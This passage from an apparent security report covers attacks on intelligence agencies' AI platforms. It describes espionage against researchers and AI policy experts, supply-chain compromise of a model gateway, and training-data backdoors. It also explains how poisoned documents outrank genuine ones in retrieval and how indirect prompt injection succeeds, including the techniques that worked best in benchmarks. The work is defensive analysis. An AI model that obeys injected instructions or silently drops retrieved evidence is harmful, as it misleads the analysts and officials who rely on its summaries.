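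The target of the breach is also weak evidence of the hackers' motive. If they chose the CIA's system to see its analysts' questions, the breach would support the theory that such platforms attract spies. But they may have had Artex try every exposed system on a long list, got in by luck, and only then found out whose system it was. According to IANS, the Times could not establish whether the activity went beyond the opportunistic probing common in earlier campaigns. The best evidence of motive would be what the hackers did once inside, such as whether they looked for the analysts' searches or copied whatever was easiest to reach.

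## Intrusions aimed at AI suppliers, researchers and policy experts

The hackers in the November breach targeted a system that the agencies used directly. An intruder could also reach an agency's AI through outsiders, such as its software suppliers, the researchers whose work goes into it and the experts who advise governments on its use. These people mostly work on ordinary internet-connected networks. State-linked groups have spied on researchers and tried to spy on policy experts, but criminals carried out the best-documented attacks on AI software. There is no public case of an intruder getting from a supplier into an intelligence agency's AI.

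### Two years in medical research networks

UNC6508 is Google's name for a China-linked espionage group. "UNC" stands for "uncategorized", which means Google has not yet matched the activity to an established group. *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (Vicens, 2026) reports that between September 2023 and November 2025 the hackers looked for information on defence intelligence, military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, AI, uncrewed vehicles, cyber warfare and medical research. Google found several victims in the United States and Canada but did not name them.

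The hackers got in through REDCap, web software that hospitals and universities use to build research databases. Vicens writes that they exploited flaws in it, but *China-linked actor spent two years inside medical research networks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google said it could not confirm how the hackers first gained access. Three months later, they installed malware that recorded passwords at login. It also altered REDCap's upgrade process so that each new version was infected.

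Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers breached North American research institutions via REDCap servers* reports that, more than a year after the first break-in, the hackers used a stolen administrator account to create an email rule called "Patroit". It forwarded any message containing one of nearly 150 search terms to a Gmail account they controlled. Organisations use such rules for record-keeping and compliance, so the hackers needed no malware on the mail system. Several terms were misspelt, which suggests that someone maintained the list by hand. One term matched a July 2025 chikungunya outbreak in China's Guangdong province, so the group's orders may have changed with events at home.

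The hackers took passwords and emails, but it is not publicly known whether any of the emails contained AI research. Coker, summarising Google's September report, says the group "specifically targets" proprietary AI research, while the accounts from June describe AI as one interest among many. A Google engineer quoted by Cybersecurity Dive named medical research, US defence strategy and advanced technology such as uncrewed vehicles as interests. The victims Paganini lists are also mostly medical, and the military ones are health institutions. The case for a link to intelligence work therefore depends mainly on the search terms, which are good evidence of what the group wanted but only weakly indicate what it obtained.

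Google has "high confidence" that the same group, UNC6508, carried out the intrusions, because they shared servers, malware and a choice of targets. It separately links UNC6508 to China because the group's priorities match those of past Chinese state espionage, but the passage Paganini quotes gives no confidence level for that link. Coker calls UNC6508 a "nation-state actor", which is more definite than this evidence supports.

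Gizmodo quotes Google's September report as saying that UNC6508 is also "researching vulnerabilities in AI models themselves". This is one of the few public signs that a state-linked group is interested in attacking AI. But the phrase could refer to flaws that would let the group mislead someone else's system, or to flaws that would only help it get round a model's safeguards and use the model for hacking.

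Hackers could learn how to deceive the landing-ship platform by stealing a researcher's email, without breaking into the platform. Suppose a university trained the image model that the platform uses to count hulls in satellite pictures of the northern shipyard. If a stolen email shows that the model mistakes landing ships for ferries when scaffolding covers the bow, the navy would know to cover the bows of its landing ships with scaffolding.

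### Phishing the people who advise on AI

In February 2026, someone posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank to ask for feedback on the military's use of Claude. The security company Proofpoint attributes the email to a group it calls TA419 (Otto, 2026, *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*). A candid reply would have given the sender useful intelligence even if the analyst never clicked on anything.

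Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes more phishing by the group in July. The first emails went out on 8 July under the name of Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, according to Greig's *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (2026). Later ones used the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. They invited people to join an AI policy committee or help with a Senate report on export controls, neither of which existed.

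These first messages did not ask for a password. If the target replied, the hackers sent a link to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. Part of the login went through Microsoft's real systems, so the victim could enter the right password and pass a second security check while the hackers copied the session data that keeps a browser logged in. A code sent to the victim's phone would not prevent this, but a passkey or hardware security key usually would because it works only with the real web address.

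The campaign targeted fewer than ten people in a handful of organisations, according to Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026). Stan's *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (2026) names one of them as Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a University of Pennsylvania centre on technology and democracy. Otto notes that Proofpoint did not say whether the hackers got into any accounts, so they may have taken nothing. The hackers used Anthropic's name as part of their disguise, but the targets Greig describes worked at universities, think tanks and law firms, not at the "AI firms" mentioned in Greig's headline.

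Proofpoint calls TA419 "China-aligned", based on the group's malware, servers and targets, but does not directly link it to the Chinese government. Greig calls the hackers government-backed. Because Proofpoint used the group's targets to connect it to China, those targets are not independent evidence of what China wants.

TA419 has targeted US and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025. AI may not have been its main interest. Proofpoint sees the group's interest in AI policy as an extension of an older interest in defence and foreign affairs, and Stan reports that Proofpoint thought the group wanted to learn how the United States makes policy more than to steal technology. Even so, people who advise on military AI may write to the officials who choose an agency's models and set the rules for using them. An intruder in an expert's mailbox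 could read those exchanges and then email an official from the expert's real account.

### Model gateways and the trade in stolen access

UNC6780, which calls itself TeamPCP, is a criminal group that works for money. In late March 2026 it claimed responsibility for compromising several widely used software tools, including the security scanner Trivy and the model gateway LiteLLM.

A model gateway is a program that sits between an organisation's software and the companies that supply its AI models. If the landing-ship platform used one supplier's model for translation and another's for drafting, its programmers would have to write a separate connection to each unless they used a gateway. The platform could then send every request in the same format, and the gateway would choose the model, add the right API key (a long password for programs) and return the answer. Such a program would be useful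 to agencies under orders to buy models from several vendors, though it is not public whether any intelligence agency uses LiteLLM.

The gateway keeps all the keys in one place. A thief who copies them can run the models at the owner's expense and may be able to read any files or conversations the supplier stores under the account. An intruder who alters the gateway could do more harm, because every question and answer passes through it. The intruder could copy the analysts' questions as they are sent, without having to find the query log.

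Google found that TeamPCP used compromised packages and malicious code contributions to get into the projects, then planted a program that stole keys to Amazon cloud accounts and to GitHub, where programmers store code. The program took the keys from computers that victims used to build software. TeamPCP is not known to have copied anyone's questions. Google's Mandiant division worked on many cases. Google said the LiteLLM compromise could expose many AI keys but gave no count. It also found that the most advanced models remained highly resistant to direct attack.

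Coker reports that by September the group's malware was stealing temporary credentials from the automated systems that build and publish software. The group could then publish altered packages that passed automated trust checks, because they came from the genuine publisher's system. This is more serious than a forged signature, which a customer can detect.

The group also attacked AI systems directly. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that it used malicious configuration files to get AI coding assistants to run its scripts. In other cases, the group hid text in program comments to make AI security scanners fail or skip the malicious code. Both techniques resemble indirect prompt injection. Their success rate is not public.

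TeamPCP first made money from stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. Coker reports that it also sells credentials for AI tools to other criminals. Mitchell describes demand for logins to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor. Google also found a dashboard, used in a separate operation, that was sorting and testing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including some keys to AI services.

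Other attackers threaten to publish what they steal instead of reselling it. In one case, attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and demanded a ransom. In another, attackers took source code, prompts and keys from a company that generates media with AI. Mitchell lists government among the sectors that have lost such material but names no agency. An intelligence service's system prompts would be just as easy to copy from a badly protected supplier.

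### Whether states could buy or copy the criminals' work

There is no public evidence that a state has bought access from TeamPCP, but it would be easy enough because a criminal seller cannot reliably check who the buyer is. Some state-linked groups already go to considerable trouble to get access to AI models through middlemen. Google describes a China-linked group, known for targeting governments in South and Southeast Asia, that uses relay software to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI models. The group wants to use these models as tools, but it could also buy access to someone else's system in the same markets.

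Most stolen keys would be useless to a spy, but a large batch might still be worth buying. If, to use invented numbers, one key in 5,000 belonged to a company that supplies an intelligence service, and one key in five still worked when the spy tried it, a batch the size of the one Google found would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one useful key (1 − 0.99996²³⁸⁰⁰). A criminal who could not tell which keys were useful would charge no more for them than for the rest.

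Paying others to break in may already be normal practice. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) describes a China-linked phishing group that probably only gains access to email accounts, perhaps under a specific contract. But a contractor can attack the people its client names, whereas criminals sell whatever access they happened to get. They may also have sold the same access to an extortion gang, whose demand for money will alert the victim. Buying access from criminals therefore looks like a poor choice for a service that wants to reach one particular agency.

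A state copying the group's method is more plausible. Coker quotes Google's forecast that the publicity, the apparent success and the open release of the group's malware "will likely spur adversary emulation". States had already seen such a method work in Russia's SolarWinds operation, but the free malware makes it cheaper to use and offers some cover. If a spy service used TeamPCP's tools against a gateway supplier, investigators might well mistake the break-in for another criminal theft and never check whether questions had been copied.

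### A path from a supplier to the landing-ship platform

Suppose the service runs the landing-ship platform on an unclassified network and uses a free gateway that a small company maintains. The shipyard country's service decides to get the analysts' questions through that company. Three ordinary protections could stop it: isolation (no connection between the platform and the internet), separate credentials (a different key for each system) and version control (a record of every past version of a program and who changed it).

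| Step in the attack | Protection that could break the path | What might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder takes over a developer's account at the gateway company | Passkeys or hardware keys for all developers | A bribed developer |
| The intruder adds hidden code to the next update | Version control, with a second person approving every change | Code added after approval, while a machine builds the finished package |
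| The service installs the update | Version control at the service, which tests each new version against the old one | A small change that the testers miss |
| The intruder uses the gateway's keys to enter the document store | Separate credentials, so that those keys work only for the models | Questions and answers passing through the gateway |
| The gateway sends the analysts' questions abroad | Isolation | Tampering that needs no outside connection |

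TeamPCP's attacks show that the early steps can work against commercial software. TeamPCP was also able to publish through a genuine build system, so approving the source code is not enough. The service could build the gateway itself from the approved code, then compare the result with the package the company published. It could also check the software again after installation, because UNC6508's malware infected clean REDCap upgrades on the victim's own server.

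Separate credentials are probably the cheapest of the three protections. If the gateway can call the models but cannot open the document store, an intruder who steals its keys gains much less. Separate credentials do not protect the questions, which the gateway has to read to do its job.

Isolation protects better against theft than against corruption. The altered gateway could collect a year of questions but would have nowhere to send them. Hidden code that added a misleading instruction to every question about the northern shipyard would work just as well on a closed network, although the intruder could not see the answers or adjust the wording. The service might catch the change by comparing what each analyst typed with what the model received, provided it records both outside the gateway.

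Testing updates also takes time. If the service waits three weeks before installing a new version, other customers may find out first if it is malicious. But waiting leaves known flaws unfixed for those three weeks, and programs like Artex look for such flaws. The service could install urgent security fixes immediately and delay other updates, but an intruder who knew this policy would label a malicious update as an urgent security fix.

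## Experiments that corrupt what the model learns or reads

An attacker can also corrupt the landing-ship platform without changing its software, by writing text that ends up in the model's training data, in the document store or on a web page that an agent opens. Researchers have made all these attacks work in the laboratory. Success rates ranged from under 1% to about 90%, depending largely on what the attacker knew, how many tries the test allowed and how the researchers chose the attacks.

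### Backdoors from poisoned training data

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary testing is likely to miss it because the tests are unlikely to include the trigger. To plant a backdoor by poisoning, an attacker writes documents in which the chosen behaviour follows the trigger, then gets them into the training data so that the model learns the pattern.

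*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to corrupt a model. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. At 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens, the attacker would need roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in these experiments. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training data. Each document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it met the trigger.

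The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not stop the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged, and the successful backdoors raised the score by more than 200.

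The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. In one experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a trained model. The trigger then made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when the team increased the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

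These results do not show that 250 web pages could turn a commercial model against an intelligence agency. Gibberish would disrupt an analyst's work, but the analyst would notice it at once. The shipyard country would want a model that described new construction as repair work, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that make the model a safe and helpful assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In one study, gibberish backdoors survived such training, but the models were small. In another, backdoors lasted better in larger models, but the researchers had not planted them during the first stage.

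The team tested one possible defence, continuing to train the model on clean data. In the German experiment this slowly weakened the backdoor, and the speed varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. A developer could also filter the data beforehand or search the finished model for triggers, but the team tested neither.

Later research has extended the idea from models to agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents and treats backdoors as a separate class, including those whose trigger causes an agent to misuse a tool. It points out that an attacker can plant a backdoor long before it takes effect, which would suit a spy service that wanted to hold one in reserve until an amphibious invasion. But the review collects attacks and safeguards from other work, and does not settle whether a backdoor planted with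 a few hundred documents would survive a large developer's full training process.

To try this attack, the shipyard country's service would need to put text where an AI developer collects it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models says that the training data includes public websites gathered by a crawler, and that the company removes duplicates and filters the data with classifiers. Removing duplicates would not necessarily stop poisoned pages that all differ. As an invented example, if the crawler collected a fifth of the planted pages and the filters removed 90% of those, the attacker would need 12,500 pages to get 250 through. A state could produce that many, though a larger campaign is easier to spot.

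A closed network offers little protection, because the backdoor is already inside the model when it is installed, and the trigger can arrive later in a news article. The attacker's main difficulties are timing and targeting. Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026 with knowledge up to June, so documents meant for it had to be online months before any agency could use it. The attacker also cannot tell which supplier the agency will choose. Poisoning the public web could affect every developer that collects the same pages, but then any of their customers might find the trigger by accident and report it. A second model is an imperfect check on the first because both may have learned from the same pages, so a new satellite image of the shipyard is a better check.

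### How five passages can beat a million

Poisoning the document store is quicker than poisoning the training data because the model does not have to learn anything. The attacker only needs the retrieval system to return the planted text when an analyst asks a particular question.

The system ranks stored passages by how similar the numbers that represent them are to those that represent the question. A common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists, *a* and *b*, as if they were arrows:

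similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The top half of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "What has changed at the northern shipyard since March?" becomes (0.6, 0.8). A genuine port notice, which mentions the yard among tide times and berth numbers, becomes (1, 0). A planted article written to answer that exact question becomes (0.8, 0.6). All three arrows have length 1, so the notice scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, while the planted article scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

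This calculation does not measure whether a passage is true. Genuine documents are also at a disadvantage because their writers had purposes other than answering the analyst's question, while an attacker can write a passage solely to answer it.

Now suppose the platform holds a million passages and gives the model the five that rank highest. The attacker plants five articles, 0.0005% of the store, saying that the yard has done only repairs since March. If the best genuine passage, the analyst's own note about a new hull, scores 0.82 and the planted articles all score above 0.85, they take all five places. The note ranks sixth, so the model receives five accounts that agree with one another and none that contradict them.

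*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced this kind of attack. Planting five texts for each target question in a store of millions produced the attacker's chosen false answer 90% of the time. The researchers designed versions for attackers with and without inside knowledge of the system. They tested several defences and found them insufficient.

A year later, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question and still reported better results than existing attacks on several datasets. Using one text is harder because the model also reads more genuine passages. On the landing-ship platform there would be four, and the planted article would have to make the model disregard them. An article presented as a correction to earlier reports might do that on a platform built to follow changing events.

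By 2026, researchers were also studying the memories that agents keep between tasks. Truong-Le and colleagues grouped attacks on memory with attacks on document stores because poisoned material can persist in both and influence later decisions. If the platform's agent saved "northern yard: repairs only" in its notes, deleting the original article would not remove the claim from the notes.

These experiments start with the planted text already in the store and a target question that the attacker has chosen. A real attacker has to get past the first condition and guess at the second. The earlier comparison of operations against the landing-ship platform gave planting documents a 3% chance of changing the minister's decision. That estimate included a 50% chance of retrieval and a 50% chance that the model would repeat the claim. Replacing both with the 90% from *PoisonedRAG* gives:

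0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 10.8%

The expected gain rises from 1 point to 8.8, which is still less than the 10 points for breaching the platform. The remaining obstacles are mostly human, since the analyst has to believe the answer and the minister has to act on it.

An attacker may not need to know the exact question, because questions with similar meanings produce similar lists of numbers. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes an earlier attack that adjusted individual words in the planted texts to bring them closer to a set of questions. An intruder who had copied the query log would not need to guess the questions.

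Planted text faces less competition on obscure subjects. Thousands of genuine passages compete for the five places when the subject is a war that hundreds of newspapers cover, but there may be only a few dozen about one shipyard in a closed country, many of them irrelevant. Intelligence questions are often about obscure subjects, so a published success rate could be too low for them. It could also be too high, because agencies have sources the attacker can't write to, such as their own satellites and intercepted messages. These sources help only if the retrieval system or the analyst consults them.

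Retrieving more passages makes the attack harder but does not stop it. If the platform gave the model 50 passages, five planted ones would make up only a tenth of them, but an attacker could write 50. Limiting each publisher to one passage would probably help more, because five planted articles would then need five separate websites that the feeds accept. That would be difficult for a small group, though some states already run networks of websites. The articles would still enter a closed network through its approved feeds, but the attacker could not test them by querying the platform.

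Other defences check the model or the documents for signs of poisoning. *RevPRAG* uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing an answer, to detect when that answer is based on poisoned text. An agency can read these activations if it runs a freely available model itself, but may not be able to if a supplier runs the model. Checking where documents come from does not require this access, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it requires institutions to cooperate in ways that current arrangements do not provide for. A small port newspaper is unlikely to sign its articles digitally so that foreign intelligence services can verify them.

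### Text that gives the model orders

A planted article that says the yard is doing repairs gives the model false information. Indirect prompt injection instead gives it an instruction, such as to leave the northern yard out of its summary. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's and user's instructions over anything in a retrieved document. Because the model receives all of this text as a single stream, training makes it less likely to follow instructions in a web page but does not guarantee that it won't.

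An attacker only needs to place content where the agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a database record, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The survey cites attack success rates above 60% in benchmarks of leading models and of 50% to 80% in a study of working coding agents.

Developers now report much lower attack success rates for some new models. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) writes that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the hostile instruction conflicts with higher-priority ones, and 97.13% of indirect attacks. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, 287 times as often as direct ones. If that rate held on the landing-ship platform, about 29 of every 1,000 hostile pages the agent read would succeed.

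The largest public test was a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI labs and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and left no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing message contained a hidden instruction to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. If an agent omitted a report of a new hull in the same way, the analyst would see nothing wrong with the summary.

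Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, so a persistent attacker could still succeed against it. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

The attacks that worked best show that models struggle to tell who is speaking. The most successful technique imitated the model's own reasoning, so that what the attacker wanted looked like a conclusion the model had already reached. Imitating the markers that separate one speaker from another also worked well, especially against the Claude and GPT models. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. This suggests a weakness in how developers generally train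 models to follow instructions, not just a fault in one product.

Attackers in the contest had unusual advantages because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that must succeed in a single turn. This is reasonable given what the attackers knew, but less so given their skill and effort. The participants ranged from beginners to experts and shared $40,000 in prizes, while a state service could have a trained team work on one target for months.

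### Why the published rates differ so much

How text reaches an agent can matter as much as which model the agent uses. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions placed in a group chat succeeded against every model tested, while those sent by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time. The paper attributes this at least partly to how the agent handled chat messages, so an agency could reduce its risk by changing the software around the model. If analysts paste foreign posts into a shared internal chat that the agent reads, the agent may be more likely to follow instructions in those posts than if it had read them on the web.

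Buying a more capable model is not a dependable remedy. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that an AI judge rated 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, averaged across models. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed 26.3% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano, a smaller version of GPT-5. The overall rate fell to 15.4% when the researchers replaced the AI judge with a fixed set of checks.

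Testing only attacks that have already worked raises the failure rate much more. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate rose from 8.5% to 45%, and Opus 4.5's from 0.5% to 2.5%. The rates rose because the rerun excluded participants' failed attempts, which the first figures had included, not because the models had become weaker.

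Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

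If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 98% after 20 attempts. The much slower rise suggests that some test cases were easy to break and others resisted almost every attempt. A single average can therefore mislead an agency in either direction, because its platform might resemble a case that withstood all 200 attempts or one that was broken on the first.

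### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Most benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks. Developers can improve their models against known attacks, so a good score may be a poor measure of resistance to new ones. An adaptive attacker observes what fails and revises the text until something works.

Anthropic published results from both kinds of test in September 2026. For the fixed test, Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from its contests, chosen because they had worked on several models. For the adaptive test, it used Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice, in 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. The table shows results for a newer and stronger version of Shade. "Probes" are extra safeguards that inspect text from outside before the model acts on it.

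| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 tries | Stronger Shade: successful attempts, no probes | Stronger Shade: successful attempts, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Fable 5.1 was the most robust model Anthropic had tested on the fixed attacks, yet without probes, more than half of Shade's attempts against it succeeded. Only 0.3% of the fixed coding attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 tries, so the fixed test's inclusion of other tasks does not explain the gap. Even with probes, Shade succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

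These conditions are harsh because Shade had practised on the same scenarios it was tested on, and a real attacker would rarely get 200 tries at an unfamiliar system without anyone noticing. Anthropic describes the exercise as a stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking increased exposure to the attacks in the stronger Shade test, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they block. About 64% of the test's requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

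Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable when it answers alone. The requests that reached it were the ones its safeguards had not flagged, so they may have contained weaker attacks. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan trained the original Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. Shade had therefore adapted to the scenarios but not necessarily to Fable 5.1, and an attacker who practised directly on the new model might do better.

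Results were much better outside coding. Shade succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts when Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen. In a browser test, none of the attacks worked once Anthropic turned on both its probes and a filter that blocks dangerous actions. But its testers had developed those attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the two safeguards, so this was closer to a test of fixed attacks.

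PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that generates new attacks from real cases, also suggests that fixed tests can miss weaknesses. The company says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss, but if the claim is right, a buyer who looked only at other benchmarks would have seen no successful attacks on the model.

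These figures soon go out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on 9 November, so an agency choosing a model in December would need new tests of the version it planned to install.

### Injection on an intelligence platform

An open-source intelligence platform gives an attacker many chances, because its purpose is to read strangers' text and each hostile page its agent opens is another attempt. Agencies also increasingly use commercial models, so the shipyard country's service could buy access to the same model and practise in private. If it didn't know which model the agency used, it could practise on the one most resistant to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked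 on Opus 4.5.

The service would still lack much of what attackers have in these tests. It would not see the analyst's question, the system prompt or the list of tools unless it had stolen them. On a closed network, an attack could still change a summary, but the service would have to make the attack work without seeing any response.

Failed attempts also leave evidence in the document store. Suppose an attacker plants 200 hostile pages and a scanner has a 5% chance of recognising each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 200 go unnoticed is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. One discovery could lead the agency to search for the rest. The probability of escaping notice would be higher if the pages were copies, because they might all get past the scanner together. Even so, a state service that wants to stay hidden has good reason to plant a few pages it has tested beforehand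 instead of hundreds.

Checking an answer against several sources helps less if the same agent reads them all, because an instruction in one can affect how it reports the others. The platform could have a separate copy of the model summarise each document without seeing the rest. Ordinary software could then list every document retrieved beside those mentioned in the final summary. If the analyst's note about the new hull was retrieved but not mentioned, the analyst would have a reason to open it.

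Dziemian and colleagues argue that training alone will not solve the problem and call for systems that prevent outside text from controlling what an agent does. On the landing-ship platform, the software could turn the analyst's question into a fixed plan before the agent opened any page: search the store, read ten documents, and write a summary. A hidden instruction to email a colleague or delete a file would then fail because neither action was in the plan. The drawback is that the agent could not follow an unexpected lead without asking.

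There is little evidence on how well most safeguards work. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source proposed a particular safeguard against a particular attack, but only 278 of these had been tested directly, and strong protection was uncommon.

Fixing the agent's steps in advance also does little to prevent the main danger for intelligence work, which is a false report. Most injection tests count harmful actions, such as running a command or changing a file. An agent that follows its plan exactly, reads the ten documents and wrongly writes "no new construction at the northern yard" has taken no such action.

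## Audits of state-made web content in chatbot answers

Researchers have tried to measure how much state-made text reaches language models outside the laboratory by asking public chatbots about false stories from pro-Russian websites. They report failure rates from 5% to about 70%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions they asked and what they counted as a failure.

### The Pravda network and its purpose

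The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy posts in bulk from Russian state media, official sites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, and publish nothing original. The Finnish company CheckFirst counted 15,046,455 articles on 88 of its websites, in 47 languages, between June 2023 and 28 October 2026 (Nelly P., 2026, *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*). The French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, with little visible effect. CheckFirst's totals average about 18,600 articles a day in 2025 and 17,300 a day so far in 2026.

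The Pravda network's sites seem to have very few human readers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of its English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the likely audience was AI. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) makes the strongest claim. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the network "almost certainly intended" to shape models' answers, and notes that the network's English site gives web crawlers a full directory of its pages.

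Each of these clues has another explanation. Any site that wants visitors from search engines publishes such a directory. Low readership may mean that the operators are bad at attracting readers, or that someone pays them by volume. Dougan's remark shows that the idea was in circulation, but NewsGuard does not say that Dougan runs the network. NewsGuard dates the network's start to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so influencing chatbots was probably not its first purpose. The Atlantic Council itself has described the copying as a likely attempt to get around sanctions on Russian news outlets. Influencing AI is a plausible aim, perhaps one the operators adopted later, but "almost certainly" is too strong without an order, a contract or an insider's account.

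DFRLab found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training data, held about 40,000 of the network's English articles by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. One monthly release of the archive holds about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single release, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

A model does not necessarily learn text that is in the archive. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large free model from Meta, the opening of an RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. It could not do the same with text from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether newer models have learned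 them. DFRLab also cites Souly and colleagues' finding about 250 poisoned documents, but changing what a model writes about a war that thousands of other sources cover is probably harder than planting a backdoor.

Openly published state media may influence training more than a covert network does. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that governments' control of their media already affects models' output through training data. Some developers now filter their training data for this influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European model, reports special filtering of Russian-language pages because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's.

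### Six audits, six definitions of failure

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from the Pravda network in a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published that October in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, put the rate at 5% and found little sign that anyone had successfully manipulated the models. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit published the same month by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found Russian state sources in 18% of answers but only two links to the Pravda network.

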